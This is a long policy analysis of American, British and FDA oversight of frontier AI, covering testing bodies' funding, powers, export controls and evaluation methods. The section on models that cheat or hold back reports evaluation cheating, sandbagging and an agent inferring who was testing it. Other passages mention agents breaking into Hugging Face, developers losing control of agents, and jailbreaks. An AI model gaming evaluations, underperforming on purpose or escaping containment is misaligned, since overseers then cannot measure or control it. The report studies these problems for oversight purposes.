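America's federal AI testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department, and has had three names in three years. Its testers are well regarded, but it has very little money and no legal power over developers. The European AI Office, by contrast, has strong legal powers but too few people who can test a model.

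The Biden administration set up the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus towards national security and foreign models. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

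### Voluntary agreements and short-lived directors

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not cover other frontier developers or give the public access to the results. The centre later renegotiated both agreements, and in May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

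By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, because when a model refuses a request, testers learn little about whether it could have carried out the task. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The centre's access is very good, but like private testers, it depends on the developers' consent.

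The centre has had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, an AI researcher, lasted four days in April 2026. MeriTalk relays a *Washington Post* report that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration over military use of its models. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment was always temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has run both NIST and the centre since then, and the centre still had no permanent director in early November.

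Only a few companies build frontier models, so most people with experience of testing them have worked for one of those companies. If someone can lose a government post because of a past job at the wrong company, the centre will find it even harder to recruit.

### What the centre's work would cost

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the centre many tasks, including testing models for national security risks, tracking Chinese AI and helping to write international standards. Congress has given the centre $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

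The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates the centre's funding at about $15 million for fiscal 2026. This includes money from a $10 million government technology fund loan, which the centre could spread over two years. The Associated Press reports $10 million a year because it counts only what Congress appropriates.

IFP estimates that a limited version of the centre would need $26 million a year. It could run basic tests on new models and write some baseline standards, but it would have little time to work with companies or foreign governments. A centre equipped to do everything in the Action Plan would need up to $84 million.

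Most of that money would pay for staff. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other running costs, which gives about $350,000 per employee. It estimates the cost of four groups of tasks, then adds leadership and support staff, a 10% allowance for other overheads, and further percentages for contractors and computing. Its rates imply roughly the following budget.

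| Item | Annual cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million | About 10 people |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million | About 70 people |
| Tracking AI progress and running tests | $13.7 million | About 39 people |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million | About 29 people |
| Leadership and support | $12.7 million | What remains of the $84 million after the other items |
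| Other overheads | $6.5 million | 10% of the items above |
| Contractors and grants | $7.1 million | 10% of staff and overheads |
| Computing | $5.7 million | 8% of staff and overheads |
| Total | $84 million | |

By the same formula, $26 million would pay for about 57 people, $15 million for 33 and $10 million for only 22.

The $84 million figure could easily be too low. IFP concedes that the flat salary it assumes understates the cost of senior technical staff. It also assumes that tests can last for many years before they need major updates, which seems optimistic. One test the centre used in July simulates an attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best models already succeed in six or seven out of ten attempts, so the test will soon be useless for telling them apart.

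The computing budget would also be too small if the centre needed its own copies of the most powerful models. Some tests require a model's weights, and storing them safely requires a facility that foreign intelligence services cannot break into. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes such a facility as part of a larger centre, which would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

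For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the White House asked for $27 million, close to IFP's estimate for a limited centre. Congress does not appear to have passed that appropriation by early December. A House bill to write the centre into law would authorise $20 million a year, although its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs about $100 million. The loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, so the centre may now have less to spend than last year.

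Outside partners can usefully do some of the work for a small agency. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, developed with the centre. The government chose the subject, and Scale tried the questions on about 30 models. The models usually answered questions even when they recognised a possible harmful use. However, Meta, a frontier developer, bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so it has a large stake in a company that helps write the government's tests.

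### The June export controls

Even good test results achieve little if officials can ignore them. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees in America, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The department gave no details of its national security concern, which officials later described as a narrow "jailbreak", or way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

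The department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls completely on 30 June, according to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI also limited access to GPT-5.6, its newest model, after discussions with the administration.

The testing centre belongs to the department that issued the order, but it seems to have had little influence on it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre had apparently tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, with little effect on the decision. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon had taken its worries about Anthropic's safety to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. Lutnick signed the order, and Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles,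 later pressed his department to restore access.

Customers lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days. In the August letter, five Democratic senators argued that such unpredictable restrictions would push businesses towards Chinese models. They reported that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the order. If they meant Hong Kong-listed Z.ai, the rise is weak evidence, because the company released an unusually capable open model on 16 June, which gave investors another reason to buy. The senators' broader point is still persuasive, since a hospital or bank cannot safely build its systems around a model that may be withdrawn overnight without explanation.

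The senators also asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates an unacceptable risk. A testing centre is well suited to answering that question, but no rule required anyone to raise it.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

Ten days before the Anthropic order, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the order on voluntary access to models with advanced hacking abilities. According to the text in the Federal Register, the order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of the work and only requires them to consult Commerce, through the director of NIST.

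The lead agencies first develop classified benchmarks, or standard tests, of how well a model can hack. They then set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is building meets the threshold. If the model does, the developer can offer the government 30 days of early access.

The government and the developer choose those partners together. A water utility or a bank, for example, could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in its systems before criminals had access to anything similar. The partners get access only after the 30 days, so the public might wait longer. An earlier draft reportedly allowed the government 90 days.

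The NSA is a sensible choice for judging hacking ability, because it has many of the government's best hackers and knows about attacks that nobody can discuss publicly. But the scheme doesn't cover other dangers, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. The Congressional Research Service adds that developers can refuse to take part and that the order provides no new money.

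Some officials complained that the order assigned a new group tasks that the testing centre was already doing, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The White House also left the centre off its list of agencies developing Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws (PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*).

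The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. This slightly overstates the director's power, since three agencies develop the benchmarks together and the director must consult others before deciding. But they all work for the same president, and a developer that thinks the benchmark is flawed can't ask an independent body for a second opinion.

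In the federation, federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory would check the government's evaluation standards. These centres do not depend on AI developers for money, but they do depend heavily on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Without published criteria, a company that the government turns down cannot tell whether it failed a security requirement or lacked connections. Early access could be worth a lot of money, because a partner can repair its systems and start using a better model before its competitors do.

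### The halt in publication

In June the administration told the centre to pause its public reports on model evaluations while agencies carried out the executive order. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo. The instruction came amid concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

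There are good reasons to keep some test material secret. Published questions can end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then show only that the model has seen the answers. A detailed account of how a model broke into a system could also help a criminal do the same. These reasons apply much more strongly to the questions and the steps the model took than to its overall score.

Members of both parties objected to the halt. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House on 30 June to let the centre publish where possible. He argued that its reports help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked Lutnick to justify the halt and the removal of the centre's directors. He also asked why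 the centre had stopped reporting on Chinese censorship and propaganda, which the Action Plan specifically required it to study (Khanna, 2026).

Contrary to news reports, the centre has not stopped publishing its research. NIST lists several later publications, including assessments of Chinese models and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks. But it lists no report devoted to an American model since late 2024, when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute. The public can therefore learn more from the US government about the dangers of Chinese models than about those of American models.

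The reports on Chinese models show that publishing test results can give companies early warning of a risk. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. On 23 July, CAISI (2026) and its British counterpart published a joint assessment. They found that the model was well behind the best American ones at hacking, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Companies had a few days to prepare before criminals could run their own copies.

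These reports also show that the government can keep a test's questions secret and still publish the scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares that model with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, partly on private tests. On a public test of models' ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. The report has no section on censorship, which supports Khanna's complaint.

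### The framework and the self-policing pact

The White House finalised the voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026), and does not appear to have done so since. Keeping the framework secret is harder to defend than keeping the benchmarks secret, because a hostile government would gain little from knowing how long a review lasts, which official decides, or how a developer can challenge the result. The five senators had asked for this information, and companies need it to plan releases.

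Trump met the leaders of large AI companies at the White House on 29 September, after a summer in which several developers lost control of their agents. That month he asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" as part of a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not said how it will check whether they comply, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026).

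The testing centre could check some of the companies' promises, such as a promise to test models for dangerous abilities. It would struggle to check others, such as a promise to isolate agents properly during tests, because that requires access to a company's internal systems and records, which the centre has no power to demand. If consumer-protection officials found out that a company was not keeping a public promise, they might be able to sue it for deception, as several states have done over ChatGPT.

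### Closer to the White House

On 12 October Reuters cited a report by The Information that three senior officials from the centre would start reporting to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the change necessary. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally.

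The June export controls are a good argument for this change. The centre had apparently tested Anthropic's model, but the people deciding how to respond paid little attention to the results. Staff who report directly to the president's advisers have a better chance of explaining in time whether a jailbreak is serious. Some people also told the Associated Press that a more prominent centre might get more money. Leaving the centre entirely with Commerce would not make it neutral either, because that department exists to promote American business.

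But a tester is useful only if it can report results its superiors dislike. This White House has promoted the AI industry, fought publicly with one of its leading companies and removed the centre's director over his past work for that company. Cairncross, one of the two officials the centre's staff would report to, also helped order the halt in publication. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice if someone did, because the centre no longer publishes reports on American models.

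The centre could work closely with the White House without losing its independence. Under the Federation of American Scientists' plan for a larger centre, the director would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with a direct line to the National Security Council in an emergency. Congress would write that role into law and receive annual reports. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would review the centre after three years.

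The informal arrangement has none of these protections. It may well make the centre more useful in a crisis, but it gives the public less reason to trust an announcement that a model is safe. Congress could address much of that problem by giving the director a fixed term and requiring the centre to publish at least a summary of each evaluation once the model is on sale.

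## Britain's AI Security Institute

Like its American counterpart, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models but has no legal power to make a developer hand one over. But it has several times the American centre's funding, and it still publishes what it learns about American models. Parliament is now considering whether to support this kind of work with legal powers.

### Staff, money and pay

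The AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a taskforce that the British government set up in 2023 with £100 million. According to its own updates, by May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, close to many of the people it wanted to hire. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and funding of about £66 million a year.

Normal civil service salaries would not have attracted these people. In 2025 AISI advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000. It could offer this much because it adds an allowance to the civil service salary. For the most junior jobs, the allowance made up nearly half the total. Even £145,000 is far less than a leading AI company would pay, but AISI can offer researchers early access to models from several rival companies.

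The institute has recruited from the companies it tests. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. Staff may be lenient with a former employer or a company they hope to join. Britain has accepted that risk, whereas the White House removed a director of the American centre over similar experience.

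The latest Budget provided another £500 million for AI security. That money must also pay for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), so AISI may receive only a small part of it.

### Access by agreement

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the leading AI companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most had not yet given AISI that access.

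Cooperation has improved a lot since then. By December 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models and had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Cohere (Beaumont 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). Microsoft followed in May 2026. Adam Beaumont, then AISI's director, attributes the companies' cooperation to the quality of its tests. The companies also benefit from the results. With OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreement, AISI attacked their protections against biological misuse and found dozens of weaknesses that the companies could then fix.

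But a company can keep its agreement with AISI and still release an important model before giving the institute access. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025. In August, *Time* reported that AISI had received access only after the launch. Google had broken no law, and AISI could do nothing about it.

### How an evaluation works

A developer normally gives AISI remote access to a model that is nearly ready for release. AISI's staff can send the model tasks but cannot copy its weights. They run the tasks many times with Inspect, AISI's own free testing software, and then read records of what the model did. The developer usually sees the findings first so it can fix any weaknesses. AISI later publishes some of the results but leaves out details that would help an attacker.

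In April 2026, for example, AISI published its results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16. AISI warned that nobody was defending the simulated network, so the test did not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

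AISI did not say whether the model was safe enough to release. Anthropic made that decision itself and initially gave access only to selected organisations.

### Test results depend on the budget

A model can often solve a harder problem if it has longer to work on it. Evaluators limit how long it works by setting a budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The AI Security Institute tested seven models on two simulated networks in a study published in March 2026. When it raised the budget for each attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens, results improved by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Each tenfold increase added roughly the same amount, so every further gain of that size requires ten times the budget.

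Newer models also did better with the same token budget. With 10 million tokens, a model from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, and one from February 2026 completed 9.8. Anyone comparing two published scores therefore needs to know both budgets, because a higher score could come from a larger budget rather than a more capable model.

MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes a warning from a July research briefing that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Low-budget tests can make a model look safer than it is, which may lead a developer or government to make the wrong decision about releasing it.

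Testing 20 models on 50 tasks each, with ten attempts per task, would cost AISI $5 million if each attempt used 100 million tokens at $5 per million tokens. If each attempt used a billion tokens, it would cost $50 million, more than half of AISI's 2025 budget. Developers could supply the computing for free, but they would then be deciding how thoroughly AISI could test their models.

Test results also depend on the number of attempts. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task 5% of the time, an evaluator who tries ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it succeed. A criminal who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 5%, the evaluator would need 59 failures in a row. AISI has released a tool that saves money by stopping each test once its result is precise enough.

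### Models that cheat or hold back

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. A model cheats when it reaches the answer in a way the evaluator did not intend, such as by finding a copy the evaluator left within reach. OpenAI's agents were trying something similar when they broke into Hugging Face.

AISI may credit a model with a skill it lacks if it counts those attempts as successes, but it may underestimate the model if it discards them, because the model might have solved the task properly had there been no shortcut. Real attackers also look for shortcuts. Someone therefore has to examine what the model did, which takes a long time when one attempt can run to millions of words.

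A model could also deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In a 2025 AISI study, one team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities. A second team tried ten methods but could not reliably tell which models were holding back. Training the models a little further on a correct answer brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too. To use that method on a frontier model, AISI would need permission to train it, which is much more than the remote access it usually gets.

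Some agents can also work out who is testing them. In April 2026 AISI ran an open-source agent in an isolated computing environment and tried to hide from it where it was running. The agent still identified AISI by name and inferred who was operating it. Rost's worry that models behave differently when tested therefore applies to government testers too.

### The ten gaps

AISI mostly studies what AI models can do. On 18 November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, whose members come from three parties, set out what Britain still lacks to respond when those capabilities are worrying. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps, most of which other governments have at least partly filled.

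| Gap in Britain | A rule elsewhere |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harm | California defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage |
| No legal power of access to models | The EU's AI Office can demand access |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Illinois requires annual audits from 2028 |
| Too little control over training, containment and internal use | California requires summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use |
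| No safety evidence required before release | The EU requires developers to evaluate the most powerful models |
| No compulsory incident reports | California allows 15 days, and New York will allow 72 hours |
| No power to restrict or stop a model | The EU can restrict a model or have it withdrawn |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | The EU's duties for the most powerful models also cover open ones |
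| Inadequate liability and redress | The EU's new product liability rules cover software |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | California protects employees who work on safety risks |

Of the gaps in the law, the lack of a power of access affects AISI most directly. The committee notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about an incident. It also does not settle what happens when AISI thinks a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees.

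Independent verification would cover claims that AISI cannot check by sending a model tasks, such as whether a developer secures its weights or monitors its own agents properly. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, gave an example when he questioned the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 30 November. He said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, according to the transcript he published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). There may have been good security reasons for the redactions, but readers cannot judge them if the company being evaluated decides what to remove.

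Some members of both houses of Parliament want the government to have the power to shut down AI systems. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords called in September for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. In the Commons, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment giving ministers "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, during an emergency. Ministers could not use these powers to stop a copy of the same model running in Texas.

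Britain's Consumer Protection Act of 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but it defines a product as goods or electricity. So someone hurt by a chatbot running on a company's servers would probably have to prove negligence to get compensation. The EU's new rules will not help her because Britain has left the EU. If AISI had published its findings, they might help her show that the developer should have foreseen the danger.

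The committee does not expect any single law to fill all ten gaps. It suggests combining specific rules with a duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

### The new clause in the cyber bill

The government has so far chosen to work through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it had already introduced for another purpose. The bill would tighten security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health, extend those rules to data centres, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

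On 12 October ministers said they would explore strengthening the bill to deal with AI systems that escape human oversight. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) also promised to look at how organisations could report near misses, and to plan with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre for emergencies involving AI agents. Much of the announcement was a list of plans for later study. The more immediate measures were to extend two pilots that had already helped find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in government systems, and to run new AISI evaluations of the latest models. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told developers not to release a system if they could not control its risks, but no British law required them to comply.

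A week later the government tabled a new clause. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause's purpose is to find out how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and secondary legislation will set out the details after consultation. Ministers write secondary legislation under powers in an act, and Parliament can usually approve or reject it but not amend it.

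Smith (2026) takes a much less favourable view in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. She writes that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models, make them run their own tests and penalise them if they refused. If an energy company used a model, the model's developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier. She objects that the government introduced such broad powers at the last main stage for amendments, when Parliament had perhaps one day to examine them.

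This complaint about the process is fair, and leaving the details for later makes it more serious, because companies cannot tell from a general power which models the government will test or how long a test will take. But the powers could also be too narrow. The bill might not cover a prototype that a developer uses only internally, because the developer isn't supplying it to anyone, and most of the attack on Hugging Face came from such a prototype. Rules written for cybersecurity would also be poorly suited to a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

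Smith also worries that regulation will delay British access to the best models. She cites a finding by the Centre for the Governance of AI that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with America. Britain had no law on frontier models at the time, so privacy law is a more likely cause of the British delays. Still, a new testing requirement could add to them. Because Britain depends heavily on foreign models, it would have little leverage over a developer that launched elsewhere first.

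As of early December 2026, none of this appears to have become law, so Britain still has no statute that lets AISI or anyone else demand a frontier model for testing. The Prime Minister's Office said on 30 November that the government "will pass" the bill. It also promised another amendment that would commit ministers to review whether the rules should cover government services.

### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

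AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November about AI companies using AI to build their next models. They made the letter public the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They believe AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but stress that they are highly uncertain. They also wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

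The letter had an immediate effect. Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the day after it was written, and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair. By contrast, American officials apparently paid little attention to their own testers when restricting Anthropic's models in June.

However, Burnham could only ask the developers to act. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He also wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and using AI for good. He suggested that independent experts might work inside the companies, much as Trahan's revised bill proposes in America.

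### Would powers cost AISI the companies' trust?

The main argument against giving AISI legal powers is that developers could become less open with it. A statute can make a developer hand over a model, but it is much harder to make the developer's engineers explain where they think the model is weak, or spend a month working with AISI on a better test. AISI has been attacking the systems that some developers use to monitor their own AI, which requires considerable trust. If its findings could lead to a fine, company lawyers would probably want to approve every conversation.

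But a company can withdraw voluntary cooperation at any time, and it has most reason to do so when a test might delay a valuable release. Google gave AISI late access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which shows that even a company with a long relationship with the institute may not wait for its tests. A developer that cooperates also risks losing time to a competitor that doesn't, whereas a legal duty would apply to both.

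Europe provides some evidence that a regulator can have enforcement powers and still get developers to cooperate. Most of the leading Western developers signed the EU's code of practice knowing that the AI Office would soon be able to fine them. When the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were insufficient, the office could demand more, whereas AISI would have had to accept the first set. But the AI Office's powers are only four months old, and developers may become less open once it starts imposing fines.

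One way to protect AISI's relationships is to give the power to punish to another body. The Commons committee says that AISI is not a regulator and that a government accountable to Parliament should decide which risks society accepts. Those decisions require weighing a model's dangers against its benefits to hospitals or businesses, which is a political judgment rather than a measurement. Separation would also help keep the testers honest, because a regulator that had allowed a model onto the market would be embarrassed to report six months later that it had missed a problem.

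British aviation already separates investigation from regulation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch can enter premises and demand evidence, but it cannot punish anyone and does not assign blame in its reports. The Civil Aviation Authority licenses airlines and can ground them. AISI could similarly have a legal right to test models while a separate regulator decided what to do about the results.

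The comparison is imperfect because accident investigators mostly study crashes that have already happened. AISI's results could determine whether a product goes on sale, so developers would be guarded with it even if another body issued the order blocking the sale. A separate regulator would also need its own experts, or it would have to accept whatever AISI and the developers told it. Britain has already found it hard to hire for AISI, which might lose staff to the new regulator.

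The power AISI most clearly lacks is a fairly modest one, the right to test each new frontier model for a fixed period, perhaps three weeks, before the developer releases it in Britain. Parliament could grant this right. A short limit would keep the delay for British users small, and developers that already cooperate would have to change very little. The right would be difficult to enforce against a company with no British business, but most of the leading American developers have offices in London, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters there.

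## Medicine and legal advice: approvals, professional licences and supervised trials

Giving AISI three weeks to test a frontier model before its release would be new, but some industries have long needed permission before offering a product or service. In America, a company generally needs clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a medical device that carries any real risk, and a person needs a state licence to practise medicine or law. Legislators wrote the device rules for products with a defined use and the licensing rules for people, so neither set fits very well when a language model interviews a patient and then renews her prescription.

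### How a device gets onto the market

The FDA requires the most evidence for the riskiest devices, such as artificial heart valves, which usually need clinical trials. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the "De Novo" route, in which the FDA reviews its safety and effectiveness and sets conditions for later devices of the same kind. Most other devices that need review go through "510(k)" clearance. The company must show, often without a clinical trial, that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.

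LumineticsCore, which the FDA authorised through De Novo in 2018, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting them. In a trial of 900 patients, it detected the disease in about 87% of those who had it and correctly ruled it out in about 90% of those who did not. Because the device checks for one condition and each result is either right or wrong, a trial of manageable size could measure its accuracy.

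The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, though the agency warns that it is incomplete. Most of the devices are for radiology, and the FDA authorised a record 331 in 2025 (MedTech Dive). FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* calculated that 96% had come through the 510(k) route when the list had 1,247 entries. A place on the list therefore usually means that a device resembles an older one, and is not evidence that patients do better with it.

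AI devices often improve with more data, but a company normally needs a new FDA clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety. To avoid this, it can ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. Suppose a company sells software that finds strokes on images from two brands of scanner. Its plan might let it add a third brand without a new clearance if the retrained software still catches 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test images.

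Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the first of these plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress expressly authorised them. By 2025, about 10% of new AI clearances included one, according to IntuitionLabs.

### Devices and decision support

Software that only advises a doctor may not count as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that makes recommendations to health professionals if it doesn't analyse medical images or similar signals and the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A program that suggests antibiotics and cites the guideline behind each suggestion can qualify, but software that reads CT scans or advises patients directly cannot.

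The FDA loosened its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the new version, the agency generally won't enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate. That helps developers of language models, which tend to give one answer. But a language model can write a convincing justification for a bad recommendation, so letting doctors review the reasoning may protect patients less than Congress expected.

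Consumer chatbots mostly fall outside the device rules because software is a medical device only if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA judges intent largely by what the company claims, and OpenAI says its health version of ChatGPT is not for diagnosis or treatment. A start-up that adapted the same model to diagnose rashes, tested it on 5,000 patients and advertised the results would need authorisation. The law therefore discourages companies from making medical claims and from running the tests that would support them.

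Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Companies are building administrative tools until the agency explains what it wants, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig".

### Why language models fit badly

As of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI or a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). The agency appears to have authorised none between then and early December. It has, however, cleared a tool from the company Aidoc that picks out urgent cases using a foundation model, a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks.

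A chatbot accepts any question and can answer the same one differently each time, so a trial can cover only a tiny share of the conversations patients will have with it. Many device companies also build on another company's model. If a supplier such as OpenAI updates or withdraws its model, the device changes too, and the manufacturer could hardly have described that change in a plan written two years earlier.

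In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on these problems. According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, the agency is considering an approach inspired by "how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed". New doctors pass exams, work under supervision and then practise where colleagues can notice their mistakes, without being tested on every possible patient. An AI device might similarly take benchmark tests and then be closely monitored. The comparison is imperfect because a student who can answer the difficult questions almost always has the ordinary competence that the exam leaves out, whereas a model can pass and then make an error that no medical graduate would.

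The paper sorts software by how close it comes to taking action itself and by how much harm a wrong output could cause. Software that explains a cholesterol result would presumably need less evidence than software that changes an insulin dose. Covington points out that the FDA doesn't say how much evidence either would need, or which uses of generative AI make a product a medical device.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. This could bring useful products to patients years earlier, but somebody has to notice when they fail. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well and that this is "not always happening".

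For devices built on another company's model, the FDA suggests that the model's developer could voluntarily give the agency a confidential file about the model. Device companies could then refer to the file in their own applications without seeing the developer's secrets.

None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is not even draft guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The paper drew hundreds of comments before the October deadline (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Groups representing doctors and hospitals asked the agency to hold developers responsible for how these devices perform (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Covington warns that formal policy could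 be years away, because the main guidance on AI devices came several years after a similar FDA paper in 2019.

The FDA has to do this while authorising more than one AI device every working day. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed some of its device reviewers, then within days asked many of them to return. That spring the health department announced 3,500 job cuts at the agency, but said reviewers would keep their jobs. It is unclear how many of the reviewers can evaluate a language model. The FDA is still in a much stronger position than CAISI or AISI, because it can keep a device off the market until the company supplies evidence, and fees from companies help pay for the reviews.

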